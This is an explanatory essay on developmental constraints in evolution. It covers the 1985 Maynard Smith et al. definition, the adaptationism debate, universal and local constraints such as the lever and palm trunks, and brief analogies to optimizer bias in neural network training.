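# Developmental constraint: its definitions and kinds since 1985, and their use in separating optimizer bias from loss preference

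## Production and sorting: the background

A developmental constraint is a bias or limit on which variant organisms arise in evolution, caused by the way organisms develop. Nine biologists and philosophers gave the term its standard definition in 1985. For example, no vertebrate has six legs. Six-legged vertebrates may have appeared now and then and left few descendants, or vertebrate embryos may almost never build a third pair of limbs, so that natural selection had nothing to remove. Either explanation would account for the gap among living animals, and biologists have argued for more than forty years about how to tell them apart. Researchers who train artificial neural networks face a similar problem when training ends in one solution although others would have scored just as well.

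### Two steps that alternate

An organism's genotype is its hereditary make-up, chiefly its DNA. Its phenotype is the set of its characteristics, such as size, shape, metabolism and way of moving. Wilhelm Johannsen, a Danish plant physiologist, introduced both words in 1909, based on breeding experiments with beans. Dietrich and DiMarco (2026) explain in *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* that Johannsen used "phenotype" in a statistical sense, for the centre around which measurements of a population cluster, and that the present meaning came later. Development is the process by which a fertilized egg becomes an adult, as cells divide, move, stick together, specialize and die. A mutation is a change in the hereditary material, and it can make an offspring differ from both parents.

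Biologists commonly describe evolution as two steps. In the first, the production of variation, mutation and development generate new variants. In the second, sorting, existing variants become more or less common. *How many processes are responsible for phenotypic evolution?* (Fusco 2001) treats natural selection and random drift as the two forms of sorting. Under selection, an organism's features affect how long it lives and how many young it leaves. If crabs crack thin-shelled snails more often than thick-shelled ones, for example, thick shells spread. Under drift, the features make no difference, as when a storm kills half the snails on a beach and most of the dead happen to have stripes. Either process can eliminate a type but cannot introduce a new one, so sorting, as Fusco stresses, cannot explain why a new form appeared.

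The steps then repeat. The survivors of one round are the parents of the next, and what they are affects what they can produce.

### From genes to shells

A mutation alters the genotype, whereas selection acts on the phenotype. This is why, according to *The Arrival of the Frequent*, evolutionary dynamics depend on the relation between the two. This relation, called the genotype–phenotype map, links genetic differences to the differences they lead to in organisms through development. The embryologist Conrad Waddington and the geneticist Richard Lewontin proposed early versions of the map. According to Nuño de la Rosa and Müller (2024), in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, the Catalan evolutionary biologist Pere Alberch made it a central tool for studying how development affects the capacity to evolve.

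Coiled shells are a convenient example because a few numbers describe most of their shape. *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* recounts how, in the 1960s, the palaeontologist David Raup used an analogue computer and an oscilloscope to draw the shells that four geometric quantities allow. Raup had built a morphospace, an abstract space in which each point is a possible form. Two quantities from *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, a study of an extinct group of marine animals, are enough here. W is the factor by which the shell's radius grows with each full turn; at W = 2 it doubles. D is the ratio of the coil's inner radius to its outer radius, so a higher D means a looser coil with a wider hollow in the middle. Each shell is then a point on a graph of W against D. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*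 describes how Raup could use his morphospace to ask why nature lacks some of the shells that the geometry permits.

Now add a genotype. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three genes shape the shell, and that each comes in two versions, 0 and 1. The shell grows fast (high W) only if genes A and B are both 1. It coils openly (high D) only if A is 0 and C is 1. The eight possible genotypes then give these shells:

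| Shell | Genotypes (A, B, C) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth, tight coil | 000, 010, 100, 101 | 4 |
| Slow growth, open coil | 001, 011 | 2 |
| Fast growth, tight coil | 110, 111 | 2 |
| Fast growth, open coil | none | 0 |

No shell in this morphospace combines fast growth with an open coil, because fast growth needs A to be 1 and an open coil needs A to be 0. Selection played no part in creating this gap. The shells that do occur are not equally likely to arise, since a genotype picked at random gives a slow-growing, tight shell half the time. Ancestry also matters. Genotypes 000 and 010 build the same shell, so selection on shell shape favors neither, but a single mutation can produce a fast-growing shell from 010 and not from 000. Drift may determine which of the two genotypes a population carries, and therefore which shells can arise next.

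Real maps are larger and also uneven. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* gives the genetic code as a small example. Of the single-letter DNA changes to the code for the amino acid methionine, one produces the code for valine, two produce a code for leucine and three produce a code for isoleucine. Even if all these changes are equally likely, isoleucine will turn up three times as often as valine.

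Alberch drew the same kind of diagram for embryos, with two developmental quantities as axes and a region for each phenotype. Within a region, many combinations of the two quantities produce the same phenotype. Phenotypes with large regions are stable, but near a boundary a small change in the quantities can produce a different phenotype.

In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) studied whether such unevenness matters once selection is at work. They used "biomorphs", the branching stick figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins devised to show what selection can do. A fixed drawing rule produces each figure from nine whole numbers. The team examined all 46,118,408 genotypes within a limited range of those numbers and found that some figures were many orders of magnitude more likely than others to arise by random mutation.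 In simulated populations that could evolve either of two figures fitter than the starting one, the figure that arose more often took over first across a range of fitness values, even though the other was fitter. The result shows that production can outweigh sorting, but biomorphs are not animals, so it does not show how often this happens in nature.

### Adaptationism and the objection of 1979

For much of the twentieth century, most evolutionary biologists emphasized sorting. The views that go with this emphasis are called adaptationism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* distinguishes three claims among them. The empirical claim is that selection is strong enough, and free enough from constraints, to explain most traits. The explanatory claim is that adaptation is the main thing evolutionary biology has to explain. The methodological claim is that biologists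 should look for an adaptation first, because that is the quickest way to find the true cause, whatever it turns out to be. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr accepted the methodological claim and the importance of explaining adaptation, but rejected the empirical claim.

Whether biologists accept the empirical claim affects how they respond when a prediction fails. Suppose a biologist works out which leg length would serve an animal best, measures real animals and finds a mismatch. Someone who accepts the empirical claim will replace the model with a better one, reasoning that knowledge of the animal's circumstances is always incomplete. A pluralist, who counts historical accident and the constraints of genes and development among the important causes, may take the mismatch as evidence that selection is not the whole explanation.

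The best-known attack on adaptationism is Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They objected that adaptationists break an organism into separate traits and propose a use for each. If a trait looks imperfect, adaptationists explain the flaw as a compromise between competing uses, so even imperfection counts as adaptation and an explanation only has to be plausible.

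The spandrels of the title are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches of San Marco in Venice. Setting a dome on round arches always creates such spaces, and artists filled these with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might conclude the architect made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin suspected biologists of the same mistake. Tyrannosaurs may have used their tiny front legs in courtship, but that would not explain how the legs became tiny. Gould and Lewontin wanted to revive an older view, long popular in continental Europe, that ancestry, pathways of development and general architecture can do more than selection to determine how a lineage can evolve.

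According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, elements of the dispute date to the nineteenth century, and both positions were fully formed by about 1930 in the work of two population geneticists. Ronald Fisher thought selection was the one important influence on traits, while Sewall Wright thought other causes also had a large influence.

### The neglected step

Adaptationism had earned its prestige. Amundson recalls in *Development and Evolution* that many biologists of the early Synthesis, the theory that joined genetics to natural selection in the 1930s and 1940s, attributed the differences between related species to drift. Careful studies then showed that some of these differences were adaptive. But embryologists were troubled that such studies could be done without examining embryos.

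In the nineteenth century, almost everyone regarded heredity as part of embryology. Explaining why offspring resemble their parents meant explaining how the embryo develops that resemblance. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who had started out in embryology, separated the two subjects. By 1915, Morgan and colleagues could predict how traits are inherited by tracking genes on chromosomes, without explaining what genes do during development. Morgan openly defended this omission, arguing that the theory of the gene was sound without such an explanation. The Synthesis adopted this genetics and also left out development. Its equations track gene frequencies over time and do not represent the embryo. Amundson says that development was put into a "black box". Embryology was progressing slowly while genetics advanced quickly, and Amundson finds no sign of a plot against embryologists.

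Open conflict broke out around 1980, and palaeontologists and morphologists, who study organic form, joined the developmental side. Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, points to the 1981 Dahlem conference on evolution and development, where three separate groups discussed how the properties of cells and embryos restrict the paths open to evolution. The critics' main argument was that selection needs variants to work on. If development cannot generate a form, then explaining its absence requires studying embryos, however well the form would have done.

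The standard theory had assumed that variation is plentiful, comes in small steps and can occur in any trait. Alberch, who attended the Dahlem meeting, examined this assumption with a thought experiment in which a population mates at random for many generations, with competition and every other source of selection removed as far as possible. Under the standard theory, random variation would eventually fill most of the morphospace. Alberch instead expected separate clusters with empty space between them, because development channels many different mutations into a limited number of forms.

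The critics' case was also weak, because they knew too little about embryos to rule out a rival explanation. Amundson's example is the gorilla, whose teeth are smaller relative to its body than a chimpanzee's. Body size increases faster than tooth size as a mammal grows, so perhaps a bigger ape ends up with relatively smaller teeth. But an adaptationist could answer that selection had reduced the teeth, and the pattern of growth alone could not show which explanation was right. The population geneticists Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin also denied the charge of neglect, replying in 1982 that developmental constraints had always been an integral part of the theory. Brigandt is unconvinced, because none of the models in their reply took effective account of such constraints. Lande and Alberch were among the nine people who published the common definition in 1985.

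### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training loss is the number that training is meant to lower. It measures how poor the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and it includes any penalty the designer adds, such as one on large parameters. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The optimizer is the rule for changing the parameters step by step, starting from a set of values, usually random, called the initialization. In gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, each step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters.

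Many parameter settings can reach the same loss. For example, suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero for every pair of parameters that adds up to 2, including (1, 1) and (5, −3). On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first pair gives 1 and the second gives 5. If gradient descent starts at (0, 0), the parameters stay equal because their gradients are always equal. If each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient, they go to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), and on towards (1, 1). Gradient descent from that start never reaches (5, −3), even though both solutions have zero loss, which makes this a simple example of optimizer bias.

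Suppose the loss also includes a slight penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. That sum is 2 for (1, 1) and 34 for (5, −3), so the loss is now lower for the first pair, and training ends close to (1, 1) from any starting point. Someone who saw only the finished network could not tell whether the loss favored this pair or training merely led to it. A biologist who finds an empty region of morphospace has much the same problem, because the missing forms may have arisen and been eliminated, or may never have been produced.

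## The 1985 definition and what it says

The common definition comes from *Developmental Constraints and Evolution*, a 1985 paper by John Maynard Smith, Richard Burian, Stuart Kauffman, Pere Alberch, J. Campbell, Brian Goodwin, Russell Lande, David Raup and Lewis Wolpert. The paper came out of the Mountain Lake conference on development and evolution, which Burian, a philosopher of biology, organized. The nine agreed on what a developmental constraint is and where constraints come from. They wrote that constraints "undoubtedly play a significant role in evolution", but did not settle how that role compares with those of selection and drift, on which they said biologists hardly agreed.

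### Nine authors with different commitments

Lande had helped write the 1982 reply to the critics of the Synthesis. That reply, as Brigandt points out, defended a theory in which selection is the main guide of phenotypic evolution. By contrast, *Biblio on developmentalist critiques of neoDarwinism* (Amundson 1994), a reading list for an email discussion group, places Goodwin among the radicals who wanted to abandon neo-Darwinism altogether. A year before the joint paper, Goodwin had published an article on changing from an evolutionary to a "generative" paradigm in biology. Kauffman studied how order can arise in complex systems without selection, and at first thought this work showed that Darwinism was inadequate, according to *On the Evolutionary Significance of Developmental Constraints* (Menser 2003), a philosophy dissertation that examines the 1985 paper at length.

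Alberch took yet another position, remarking in 1980 that selection may decide who wins the game, but development picks the players, and does not pick them at random (Rasskin-Gutman and de Renzi 2009, in *Pere Alberch*, which reprints the joint paper). On this view the two kinds of explanation do not compete, because development explains where a new form comes from and selection explains whether it lasts. He therefore treated the production of form as largely independent of its usefulness. The joint paper is more cautious, allowing that selection can alter developmental processes and that in many cases nobody can say how much of a constraint is due to development and how much to selection.

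### Taking the definition apart

The paper defines a developmental constraint as either a "bias on the production of variant phenotypes" or else a "limitation on phenotypic variability". In both cases the cause has to lie in the developmental system, whether in how it is built, what it is made of or how it behaves over time.

"Bias" and "limitation" cover a range from slightly uneven odds to complete absence. In the invented example of the three shell genes, the absence of a fast-growing, open shell is a limitation, and the higher odds of a slow-growing, tight one are a bias. Brigandt stresses that the definition includes any such bias, not only impossibility. Maynard Smith and colleagues thought that biases fit the diversity and unpredictability of evolution better than absolute prohibitions. They also argued that a bias can change the outcome without ruling anything out, because a lineage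 that is more likely to start down one path may never take the other.

The word "production" places the constraint before variants are sorted. Gould and Lewontin had used "constraint" in 1979 for a limit on the power of selection. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller credit Alberch and others with moving the idea to the step at which variants arise. This change matters for explaining malformed animals, which interested Alberch because the same malformations keep appearing in an orderly way despite strong selection against them. Selection can explain why so few of these animals survive, but not why embryos go wrong in these few ways rather than countless others. Under the 1985 definition, only the limited range of malformations is evidence of a developmental constraint.

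The other half of the definition is less precise because "variability" has two possible senses. It can mean the capacity to vary, as Alberch's expositors use it in the 2009 volume. A limitation on variability is then again a limitation on what development can produce. But it could also mean the variation present in a population, which selection routinely reduces. Only the requirement of a developmental cause rules out this second reading.

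That requirement concerns the present cause of the bias, whatever its history. A developmental pathway that now makes some variants rare counts as a constraint under the definition, whether or not past selection helped shape it. Menser regards this as an improvement on Gould and Lewontin, who treated developmental constraints as a legacy of a lineage's history, often of past selection, and put general rules of construction in a separate class.

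Finally, the definition does not mention adaptation. Amundson points out in *Two Concepts of Constraint* that the 1985 paper's diagram of possible coiled shells, like many diagrams in developmental biology, has no axis for fitness. A biologist can therefore show that snails cannot grow a certain shell even if nobody knows whether it would be useful to them. Galis (2018), in *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals*, instead begins from the observation that evolution has not reached all the profitable regions of the space of phenotypes. Identifying a profitable region requires some knowledge of fitness, whereas a constraint in the 1985 sense could equally exclude a useless form.

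### Where constraints come from

Some constraints follow from the laws of physics and the properties of materials. The paper's example is the lever. If a muscle pulls on a bone 2 centimetres from the joint and the foot is 20 centimetres from the joint, the foot moves ten times as fast as the point where the muscle attaches, but pushes with a tenth of the muscle's force. Attaching the muscle at 4 centimetres doubles the force at the foot and halves its speed. A stronger muscle could compensate, but a change in the skeleton's shape alone cannot increase both force and speed. A biologist can explain why this trade-off applies to every animal without knowing anything about the animal's ancestors.

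Other constraints come from the dynamics of complex systems, in which many parts affect one another. Such systems often settle into a few characteristic behaviours, including steady states, regular cycles such as the heartbeat, and waves such as nerve impulses. Waves of pigment formation in a snail's mantle, the tissue that lays down the shell, can produce bands on the shell. Geometrically similar patterns appear on feathers and on the coats of mammals. Maynard Smith and colleagues concluded that physical and chemical processes generate such patterns easily, even in very different surroundings.

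In another of Menser's examples, hair follicles form when a sheet of cells folds inward, and feathers begin when a sheet folds outward. The direction depends on how strongly filaments inside the cells contract. If that strength gradually increases past a threshold, the sheet buckles the other way, with no form in between. A small genetic change can therefore cause a large change in form, or none at all.

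The paper offers a more speculative case from Kauffman's work on cell types. As an embryo grows, each cell type can give rise directly to only a few others, usually one or two, although the body may eventually contain more than a hundred types. Development therefore branches, and what a cell can become depends on the branch it is already on.

Another source is the way genetic information is stored and retrieved. Genes are part of an organized system, and its organization affects how likely a lineage is to produce a favourable new genotype. Near the end of the paper, Maynard Smith and colleagues add that mutation itself may be biased. For example, the genetic code makes mutations more likely to change methionine into isoleucine than into valine. They also mention enzymes that alter a gene in direct response to the environment. Menser doubts that such a response is a "bias" in any usual sense,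 and takes the example as a sign that the paper uses its own term inconsistently.

The remaining source is the set of developmental pathways that a group of organisms has inherited. This is what most biologists mean by developmental constraint, and it takes up much of the paper. Palm trees are one example. Most trees thicken their trunks as they grow, which allows the trunk to taper and branch. Palms belong to a group of plants that lacks this kind of thickening, so their trunks are typically uniform in width and unbranched. A few palms do branch, but Maynard Smith and colleagues did not think this refuted the constraint, because the inherited way of growing still makes branching less likely.

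The number of sources is uncertain, though the definition does not depend on it. The paper's abstract refers to five, but Menser counts the four just described. The fifth could be the branching of cell types, which Menser places under complex systems, or the bias in mutation, which the paper discusses separately.

A more important question is whether everything on the list is developmental. Amundson says that some of it is not. The lever is an obvious candidate, since the trade-off between force and speed would apply to a skeleton however the embryo had built it. Menser defends the broad list by arguing that organisms are complex systems and that the rules governing such systems have much of their effect during development. This defence succeeds for pigment waves and folding cells, which are part of how the embryo takes shape, but it is weaker for the lever, which restricts what a finished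 limb can do.

### Recognizing a constraint, and three open questions

Biologists need more than a list of sources to tell whether a constraint is at work in a particular case. Much of the paper's evidence comes from patterns in the variation itself. Some traits are fixed in one species and variable in another, and some lineages tend to produce atavisms, in which a feature of distant ancestors reappears. These patterns would be hard to explain if all variants arose equally easily. A biologist can also work out which forms a growth process could produce, as Raup did with coiled shells, and compare them with the forms that exist. But selection might also explain either kind of evidence, and the paper adds four ways to distinguish selection from constraint.

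One of three larger questions that remained open was stasis, the persistence of a form with little change over long stretches of geological time. Participants in the 1981 Dahlem conference had attributed it mainly to developmental constraints. Maynard Smith and colleagues were more doubtful. They reasoned that if a population still has heritable variation in a trait, meaning differences that parents pass on to their young, development is evidently producing variants of it. Stabilizing selection, which removes individuals that depart from the usual form, could then keep the trait as it is without a constraint. A constraint is needed to explain stasis only where heritable variation is missing. The two-sided symmetry of many animals may be such a case, but Maynard Smith and colleagues thought there were fewer such cases than biologists had supposed.

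They also asked whether constraints could explain evolutionary trends, in which a lineage keeps changing in the same direction. They questioned the view of Fisher and another population geneticist, J. B. S. Haldane, that a bias in variation cannot move a population against opposing selection. One reason was that selection acts at several levels, from chromosomes and cells up to whole species, so the origins of a trend might be too complex to attribute to selection among organisms alone. Later simulations with biomorphs, in which the more frequent figure often beat a fitter one, do not settle whether bias can overcome opposing selection, because both figures were fitter than the one the population started from.

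The last of the three questions was how far the plasticity of organisms has itself evolved. Maynard Smith and colleagues suggested that in a stable, successful population, selection may gradually narrow the range of forms that development yields, a process biologists call canalization. They cited two races of Hawaiian fruit flies whose males use bristles on their feet in courtship. The number of bristles varied conspicuously more in a newly evolved row than in the older row beside it, as one would expect if selection had not yet had time to make the new row's development reliable. Selection can therefore create a developmental constraint, which makes it harder to treat selection and constraint as rivals.

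### Why opponents could accept it

Menser observes that people who disagree about almost everything else in this debate cite the 1985 paper as the standard source. They include the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the biologist Richard Dawkins, who both emphasize selection, and Goodwin, who does not. Menser offers three possible explanations. The main disputes about evolution may not depend on what anyone thinks of developmental constraints. The definition may be so minimal that each side can adapt it to its own purposes. Or some of those who accept it may hold other views inconsistent with it. Menser favours the second and thinks the word "bias" is partly responsible.

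Under the 1985 definition, a developmental system is constrained if it produces some variants more often than others. Every real developmental system does this, so the claim that developmental constraints exist says very little. An adaptationist can accept it and still hold that the biases are usually small, that selection overcomes them in time, or that past selection created them, while a critic of adaptationism can hold that they determine most of what evolution can do. The definition can't settle this disagreement because it provides no measure of a bias's strength and no baseline from which to measure it.

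Amundson's *Two Concepts of Constraint* criticizes the 1985 paper's tone as much as its content, calling it "too cooperative" because it gives readers no sense of why anyone would dispute the importance of these constraints. The reading list makes the same criticism, though it recommends the paper as an excellent introduction. Goodwin's own writings are one place to learn what the dispute was about.

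The word "constraint" was something of a compromise. Amundson argues in the abstract of a later talk, *Why are developmental constraints "constraints"?*, that biologists had come to picture selection as a force that pushes populations uphill towards better adaptation. This left few metaphors for the role of development, and the simplest was something that holds the force back. Development makes evolutionary change possible as much as it restricts it, so "enablement" would have been just as accurate. The 1985 definition avoids the metaphor by using the word "bias", since a bias can favour a form as well as hinder it, but the name "constraint" encourages readers to look only for missing forms.

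Menser also charges that the paper starts with a developmental account of constraint and ends with a selectionist one, citing mainly its kangaroo example. Maynard Smith and colleagues say that most populations are committed to a particular way of life. A kangaroo might eventually do better by running on two legs, but the first changes in that direction would make it worse at leaping, so selection favours changes that make it a better leaper. The paper describes this as selection biasing the variants available to later selection. Menser objects that the bias here comes from stabilizing selection and owes almost nothing to development. The commitment can also be broken, since tree kangaroos climb.

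A second part of the charge concerns what happens after selection has narrowed development. Menser accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that selection sometimes does this, but insists that the form's persistence from then on needs a developmental explanation, because there are no variants left for selection to remove. Menser adds that later laboratory studies cast doubt on whether selection uses up heritable variation in the first place, since genetic differences and heritability remained high in populations whose appearance varied little. Menser takes this to suggest that development absorbs the genetic differences before they can show. That inference is doubtful, because heritability is the share of visible differences among individuals that is due to genetic differences. Where it is high, at least some genetic differences do show, and stabilizing selection could still act on them.

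In the paper's defense, it already contains Menser's main point. Maynard Smith and colleagues state that once heritable variation has disappeared, a constraint maintains the trait instead of selection. They attribute stasis to selection only where variants still arise, which is a claim about evidence and does not make development subordinate in general. The definition is also strict enough to exclude one of the paper's own illustrations, the kangaroo, so it is not empty. If kangaroo embryos sometimes develop into slightly better runners and these leave fewer young, their scarcity results from sorting, which the definition does not count as a developmental constraint.

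Brigandt's reading suggests a more general defence. The definition concerns only the production of variants, so a biologist can accept it without conceding anything about selection. Lande and Goodwin could therefore agree on it without first settling their quarrel. Their agreement would look suspicious if constraint and selection were opposing forces, because one camp would seem to have missed what it was conceding. However, the definition gave them no way to settle the quarrel afterwards, because a bias that changes the outcome in one lineage out of a thousand satisfies the wording just as well as one that determines the outcome in nearly all of them.

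## Universal physical constraints and constraints of a lineage

Maynard Smith and colleagues also classified constraints by how many organisms they affect. A universal constraint, in the strict sense, follows from physical law or the properties of materials, so it holds for every organism and for machines. A local constraint holds for a limited group because of some feature of its members. The 1985 paper treats universal and local as ends of a continuum, and some of its best examples lie in between.

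### The law of the lever

Suppose a muscle attaches at distance a from a joint and the foot pushes at distance b. The torque, or turning effect, of a force is the force multiplied by its distance from the joint. If the limb moves at a steady speed and its weight is ignored, the two torques balance:

muscle force × a = foot force × b

Both points also swing through the same angle in the same time, so the point farther from the joint moves faster:

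foot speed = muscle speed × b/a

Multiplying the foot's force by its speed makes a and b cancel:

foot force × foot speed = muscle force × muscle speed

Suppose the foot of the earlier limb is 20 centimetres from the joint, and the muscle pulls with 100 newtons while shortening at 0.1 metres per second. The product of force and speed at the foot is 10 watts whether the muscle attaches 2 centimetres from the joint (10 newtons at 1 metre per second) or 4 centimetres (20 newtons at 0.5 metres per second). Embryos could develop limbs with many different values of a and b, but no pair of values changes the product, because the limb follows the same lever equations as a crowbar. A larger or faster muscle would raise the product, so the 1985 paper restricts the claim to an "uncompensated" change in the skeleton's shape.

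Even this example assumes that the muscle shortens at the same speed wherever it attaches. McHenry and Strother, in *Do skeletal levers have a trade-off between speed and force*, challenge the trade-off with a mathematical model in which a lever's speed does not depend on the ratio of a to b. For example, suppose a tendon stretched like a spring releases 1 joule of energy into a limb that moves like a half-kilogram weight at the foot. The foot reaches 2 metres per second whether the tendon attaches 2 or 4 centimetres from the joint, because the energy is the same. Attaching it at 4 centimetres doubles the average force on the foot and halves the distance over which that force acts. The law of the lever holds in both cases, but the trade-off between speed and force that biologists derive from it holds only for some ways of driving a limb.

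### Limits on all living things

Some recent work looks for universal constraints on living matter itself. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, estimated how much new material a cell can build per unit of energy. They assumed that a growing cell spends most of its energy on making chemical bonds. The energy of a bond is roughly the energy that holds the electron in a hydrogen atom, divided by a number f that depends on the bond's length. Dividing the mass of the new material by the energy of its bonds gives the yield Y:

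Y ≈ (A × f / n) × 2mₚ / (mₑc²α²)

A is the average atomic mass of the material, about 13, and f is about 3. n is the number of new bonds per atom. The last factor contains only physical constants: the masses of the proton and the electron, the speed of light, and α (about 1/137), which measures the strength of electromagnetic forces. It comes to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ grams per joule.

A cell that makes its own amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, needs about one new bond per atom, which gives a yield of 3 × 10⁻⁵ grams per joule. A cell that absorbs its amino acids needs about a tenth as many bonds, so its yield is about ten times higher. Measured yields for many single-celled organisms are around 10⁻⁴ grams per joule, between the two estimates. The formula does not include the organism's size.

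The same approach works less well for estimating a cell's minimum doubling time. The estimate depends very strongly on the energy barrier that molecules must cross to react. Mehta and Kondev obtain 10 seconds for a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts, 480 seconds for 0.5 and about 3,000 years for 1. The fastest known bacterium doubles in about 600 seconds, which is consistent with the estimate, but almost any observation would fit so wide a range.

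Other limits concern how living systems are organized. Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, revive an argument that any metabolism must contain cycles. Suppose reactions keep converting substances into one another while the amount of each stays constant. If substance 1 turns into substance 2, other reactions must use up 2 and replace 1, so some chain of reactions must lead from 2 back to 1. The citric acid cycle, by which cells extract energy from food, is an example.

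The biochemist Jacques Monod and Gould held that the outcome of evolution depends heavily on historical accident, and Solé and colleagues offer such arguments against that view. They acknowledge that hurricanes also run in cycles, though they are not alive, and that limits on reaction speed may be tighter than limits on energy.

Universal limits of this kind leave most features of organisms open. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) states that limits from thermodynamics, information and ecology do not determine how a living system is organized. Two proposals from 2026 are similarly general and would not explain why a palm grows differently from an oak. *What is Life?* (2026) lists six physical requirements for adaptable life, among them fast response and multiple interacting switches, but leaves open whether they set measurable limits. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway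 from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) writes its conditions as inequalities between measurable quantities, all of which must hold for life to begin and last.

### Scope and bindingness

A constraint can apply to all known life without being physically necessary. Menser, following the 1985 paper, therefore separates two measures of universality: scope, which is how many groups a constraint covers, and bindingness, which is how hard it is to break.

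Almost all amino acids can exist in two mirror-image forms, L and D. All known species build their proteins from the L form, so this constraint applies to all known life. But chemistry would also allow a protein built entirely from the D form, which would fold into the mirror-image shape. According to Menser, both forms were present early in the history of life. The restriction to one form seems to be the result of a historical event that later life inherited, much as a training run may settle early on one of several equally good solutions.

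The strength of such a constraint is hard to determine. Baxter (2025) points out in *Alternative Biochemistries of Life Making Universal Constraints Testable* that biologists usually test for a constraint by comparing a group with its relatives, but a trait that all life shares leaves no relatives to compare. Baxter suggests using artificial alternatives instead.

One test is the genetic code, which matches three-letter stretches of DNA, called codons, to amino acids. Francis Crick argued in 1968 that the code was frozen because so many proteins depend on it that changing it would probably kill the organism. Synthetic biologists have since made cells read a "stop" codon, which normally ends a protein, as an artificial amino acid, and some wild microbes have also reassigned stop codons. The code is therefore less binding than Crick thought, but reassigning a stop codon is a mild test because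 it normally comes only at the end of a gene. Other codons occur throughout genes, so reassigning one would alter many proteins in many places.

The backbone of RNA, a chain molecule that carries genetic information, has an electric charge at regular intervals. After many failures to build uncharged backbones whose strands would pair properly, some synthetic biologists concluded that the charge is necessary, because uncharged molecules become tangled. Baxter suggests that this may be a chemical constraint rather than a biological one. The charge and the genetic code are both nearly universal in life, but only the code seems to have workable alternatives. Baxter adds that researchers rarely check whether their alternatives face conditions like those in which the natural system evolved.

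The unbranched trunks of palms are an example of a local constraint. Palms, like other monocotyledons (the group that includes grasses and lilies), have no cambium, the layer of dividing cells beneath the bark that thickens the trunks of other trees. This thickening lets those trees support a crown that grows heavier as it branches. A palm reaches most of its trunk width before it grows tall, and its single cluster of leaves at the top does not become too heavy for the trunk.

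The African doum palm nevertheless forks regularly, like a candelabra. Hodge (1965), in *Branching Palms*, calls it the best-known exception in a family where branching trunks are oddities. According to *Morphology and anatomy*, a botanical account of the doum palm's genus, the stems of some species fork once or twice, and very rarely three times. Botanists have also occasionally reported branched stems in five other genera. They were still unsure how a fork forms when Tomlinson and Moore (1966) reviewed the question. An earlier botanist had inferred from a short piece of stem that the bud divides into two equal halves, but nobody had enough material to follow the process.

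The doum palm branches even though it has no cambium. Each fork adds a crown to a trunk that cannot widen in the usual way, which may be why the forks are so few. Other treelike monocotyledons have overcome a different part of the constraint by thickening their trunks with another kind of growing layer. Menser argues that such exceptions do not make a constraint unimportant, just as selection remains important even though random drift sometimes overrides it. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that a constraint with exceptions can matter. Showing that this one does would require evidence that branching arises less often in plants without a cambium, and that selection is not simply eliminating their branched forms.

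The table places these cases by scope and bindingness, together with a vertebrate example.

| | Hard or impossible to break | Breakable |
|---|---|---|
| All known life | Law of the lever | Use of L-amino acids in proteins |
| One group | Need for a notochord in vertebrate embryos | Unbranched trunks in palms |

A secure example of a constraint that is both local and very binding is harder to find. *Developmental Constraints* (Gilbert, 2000) gives the example of the notochord, a rod of tissue along the embryo's back. Adult vertebrates have little use for it, but the embryo needs it to form the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord, so losing it would disrupt much of later development. Still, the lack of exceptions in one group may mean only that none has evolved yet.

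Physical impossibility would be stronger evidence, but the constraint would then no longer look purely local. According to Gilbert, no vertebrates have wheels because blood cannot circulate to a rotating organ. Gilbert calls this a physical constraint, but it applies only to animals whose limbs need a blood supply, so the limit results from both a general law and an inherited feature.

The amino acids are also hard to classify. The restriction to L-amino acids counts as breakable in that physics permits a mirror-image form of life. But a living cell that switched to D-amino acids would have to replace thousands of molecules that fit one another, which may be practically impossible. How binding the restriction is therefore depends on the starting point. Early organisms may have been able to use either form, even if none of their descendants can now change.

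### Patterns that recur in unrelated organisms

The bands on snail shells and the stripes on mammal coats are hard to classify as either universal or local. No physical law requires an animal to have them, and snails and zebras did not inherit them from a striped common ancestor. *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* (2021) describes the Turing mechanism, one explanation biologists give for coat patterns.

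In a typical version, cells produce an activator, which stimulates its own production, and an inhibitor, which suppresses the activator and spreads farther. A spot with slightly more activator than its surroundings therefore grows stronger, while its inhibitor prevents other spots from forming nearby. As a result, a nearly uniform tissue develops regularly spaced marks. Biologists use the same mechanism to explain the spacing of hairs and feathers. The mathematics is general, but an organism can form these patterns only if it inherits tissues in which such reactions take place.

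The folding of cell sheets, which produces hair follicles and feathers, is another general process with local results. Menser mentions pocket gophers and kangaroo rats, which have fur-lined pouches outside their cheeks. Other rodents have pouches inside their cheeks, as their ancestors did. No living member of the gophers' group has both kinds, and a small change in how the tissue folds may account for the difference.

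Several biologists concluded that processes like these explain much of the form of living things. Goodwin wrote of "generic forms", which living matter tends to take because of its physical and chemical dynamics. Linde's *Two EvoDevos* describes the associated view of living matter as an excitable medium, a material in which a small disturbance can set off a wave. Goodwin applied this view to *Acetabularia*, a single-celled alga that grows rings of fine branches around its stalk. Kauffman used the phrase "order for free" for the order that complex systems produce without selection.

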